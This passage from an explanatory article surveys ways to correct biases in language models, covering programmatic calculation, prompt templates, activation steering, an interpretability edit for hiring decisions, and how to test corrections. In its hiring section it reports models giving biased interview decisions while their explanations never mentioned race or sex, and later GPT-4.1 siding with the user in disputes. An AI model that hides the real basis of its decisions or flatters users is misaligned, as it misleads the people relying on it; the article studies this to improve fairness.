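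They could also hand the calculation to a program. The model would read the problem and extract the base rate b, the rate h at which the test flags faulty parts, and the rate f at which it flags sound ones. The program would then calculate:

probability = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

This would prevent arithmetic errors. In one of Jhang's follow-ups, 4 of gpt-oss-120b's 70 answers broke off partway through a calculation with fractions. But the program would still depend on the model interpreting the problem correctly. If a manual states that one flag in ten is wrong, the chance that a flagged part is faulty is 90%. A model that used that one in ten as f would get 8.3% from the program.

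Making a model follow a fixed procedure carries a similar risk. Jhang's three-line template has the model write out the base rate, the effect of the evidence and the answer. It helped GPT-4o mini in a trial with four stories. In a larger test, however, it raised the model's average error on base-rate stories from 16 points to 25, although most of these answers were on unusual scales such as 0 to 13. It also raised the error on framing problems from 14 points to 28. Those problems call for a weighted average, so there is no belief to update.

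### Steering a model's internal signals

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. The designer first gives the model many pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and the other discouraging it. Subtracting the average numbers for the discouraging prompts from those for the encouraging ones gives a direction, v. When the model later answers a question, a program changes its numbers h at a chosen layer:

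new h = h − αv

A larger α means stronger steering.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared this method with instructions and sorted biases into four families. Judgement biases include anchoring and continuing a failing project because of past spending. Information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two texts comes first, arise from how a prompt presents its content. Social biases include filling gaps in a story with stereotypes. Response biases are habits of answering, such as picking the first option in an opinion poll.

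GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed biases in all four families. For example, they picked the first option in opinion polls 77–79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues tried to correct the biases with instructions on all three models and with steering on Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public. They measured capability with 25 tests of subjects such as medicine, mathematics and coding.

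| Family | Effect of instructions (points) | Bias cut by strong steering | Llama, gentle steering: bias / capability | Qwen, steering in capability tests: bias / capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −4.4 | 27.9% | −6% / +0.1 points | −14% / −19.0 points |
| Information processing | −1.1 | 28.4% | −5% / +0.3 points | −13% / −10.8 points |
| Social | +5.9 | 29.7% | −9% / −0.9 points | −14% / −0.3 points |
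| Response | +40.5 | 26.0% | −7% / 0.0 points | −15% / −1.1 points |

A positive effect means that instructions reduced bias. For response biases, the figure measures how little the model's choice depends on an option's position, and for the other families it measures accuracy. The average for judgement biases combines very different effects. An instruction to rely on objective facts raised accuracy on framing from 18% to 24% but cut accuracy on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, from 43% to 22%.

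The large gain on response biases may not come from the instruction. In Huang and colleagues' example, the original poll lists "get better" first, while the corrected version shuffles the options and adds a note that their order is random. Even an unbiased model that expected living standards to improve would pick the first option less often after the shuffle.

Huang and colleagues report that steering cut bias by 26–32% with negligible loss of capability in Llama, but the two results come from different steering strengths (α). They measured capability at an α of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5–9%, while the larger cuts required an α of 1.6 to 3.0. In an early trial, an α of 0.5 reduced accuracy on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" from 100% to 7%. Qwen needed strong steering for judgement biases even in the capability tests, and its score on medical exam questions fell by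 50.5 points.

A bigger doubt is that steering may have reduced the bias score mainly by disrupting the model, since a model that can no longer give a sensible answer may also fail to give a biased one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the learned direction with 100 random ones of the same length, bias fell by about as much, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. They argue that the learned directions were consistently better, by 1.6% on average, but the random ones did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons.

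Steering vectors didn't transfer between models. Huang and colleagues could detect bias-encouraging prompts from a model's activations with 98% accuracy, but a detector trained on Llama did no better than chance on Qwen, and vice versa. The two models' steering directions were also almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01. This is unsurprising because nothing in training makes the 500th activation in Llama mean the same thing as the 500th in Qwen. A designer would have to find new directions for each model.

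### An internal edit for hiring decisions

A better-targeted edit worked well in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants, using real CVs with the names changed to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In simple versions of the task, these instructions kept the gaps between groups to about 2 percentage points or less in the open models.

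The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. After they gave the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap between black and white applicants grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when these commercial models explained their reasoning before answering, but came back when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

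The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and some individual instructions left gaps of up to 15 points. Every gap favoured black over white applicants or women over men, and the gaps persisted when the researchers deleted all the diversity language from Meta's description. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason.

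Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal signals of four open models. They found one direction that separates text about black people from text about white people, and another that separates text about men from text about women. For each direction, they calculated the two groups' average positions and moved every signal to the midpoint between them. If one group averaged 2 and the other 6, every signal would move to 4. Subtracting a fixed amount, as the CogBias formula does, would keep the groups equally far apart. For example, subtracting 2 from every signal would change the averages to 0 and 4.

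The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. When a CV showed no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically black college, the models favoured the applicant. The edit greatly reduced this preference too, although the researchers hadn't used that cue to build it. Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so it is unlikely that the edit worked by disrupting the models in general.

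The edit suits decisions in which race and sex should not matter. It might cause errors elsewhere, for example when a user asks how military fitness requirements differ for men and women. Karvonen and Marks did not test such questions, and they could edit only models whose weights are public.

### Checking a correction

A designer who adds a correction should test it both with and without the irrelevant feature. Suppose a model estimates the Danube's length at 2,850 kilometres without an anchor and 3,400 with one. After a warning, the estimates are 2,300 and 2,600. The gap has shrunk from 550 kilometres to 300, but the warning has also made the answer without an anchor wrong, which a test of only the anchored prompt would miss.

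A bias score should show the direction of the bias as well as its size. Christian and Mazor gave 60 disputes to GPT-4.1 and varied which side the user was on. On average, the model's support for a side was 9.34 higher in log-odds when that side was the user's than when it was the other party's. When they told the model not to be biased in the user's favour, its average support for a side was 5.94 lower when that side was the user's. The size of the average difference fell by more than a third, but the model had become biased against its users. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, so the designer should look at individual cases too.

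A test of a correction should measure the error as well as its symptoms. When Jhang had models answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the share of answers that copied a percentage from the prompt fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by 7 points. Part of the fall in copying was unavoidable, since a number such as 80 doesn't fit on the smaller scale.

Test cases should resemble real use and differ from those used to develop the correction. The hiring instructions worked in the simple tests but failed once the prompt described an actual company, a problem that new names alone would not have exposed.

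Finally, the designer should check that the model still uses base rates when they matter. Jhang's method is to give a model the same evidence with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and fit a line to its answers in log-odds:

log-odds of answer = intercept + slope × log-odds of base rate

The slope should be 1, and a model that ignores the base rate has a slope of 0. With the factory's test, the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, and the intercept should be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ln 9 or about 2.2. The designer has to check both the slope and the intercept, because a correction that divided the odds by nine every time, like the one for nurses in stories, would produce answers of 1%, 10% and 30%. The slope would still be 1, but the intercept would be 0 because the correction had cancelled out the evidence.

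For social base rates, a designer could run Vitali and Banaji's doctor and nurse task before and after the correction, and compare the model's answers with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. Surgery is a poor choice of evidence because models put the probability that a nurse performs it at zero, which makes the base rate irrelevant. CPR, which the original study with people also used, is a better choice because both doctors and nurses perform it, so a model that had stopped using the base rate would give a visibly different answer.
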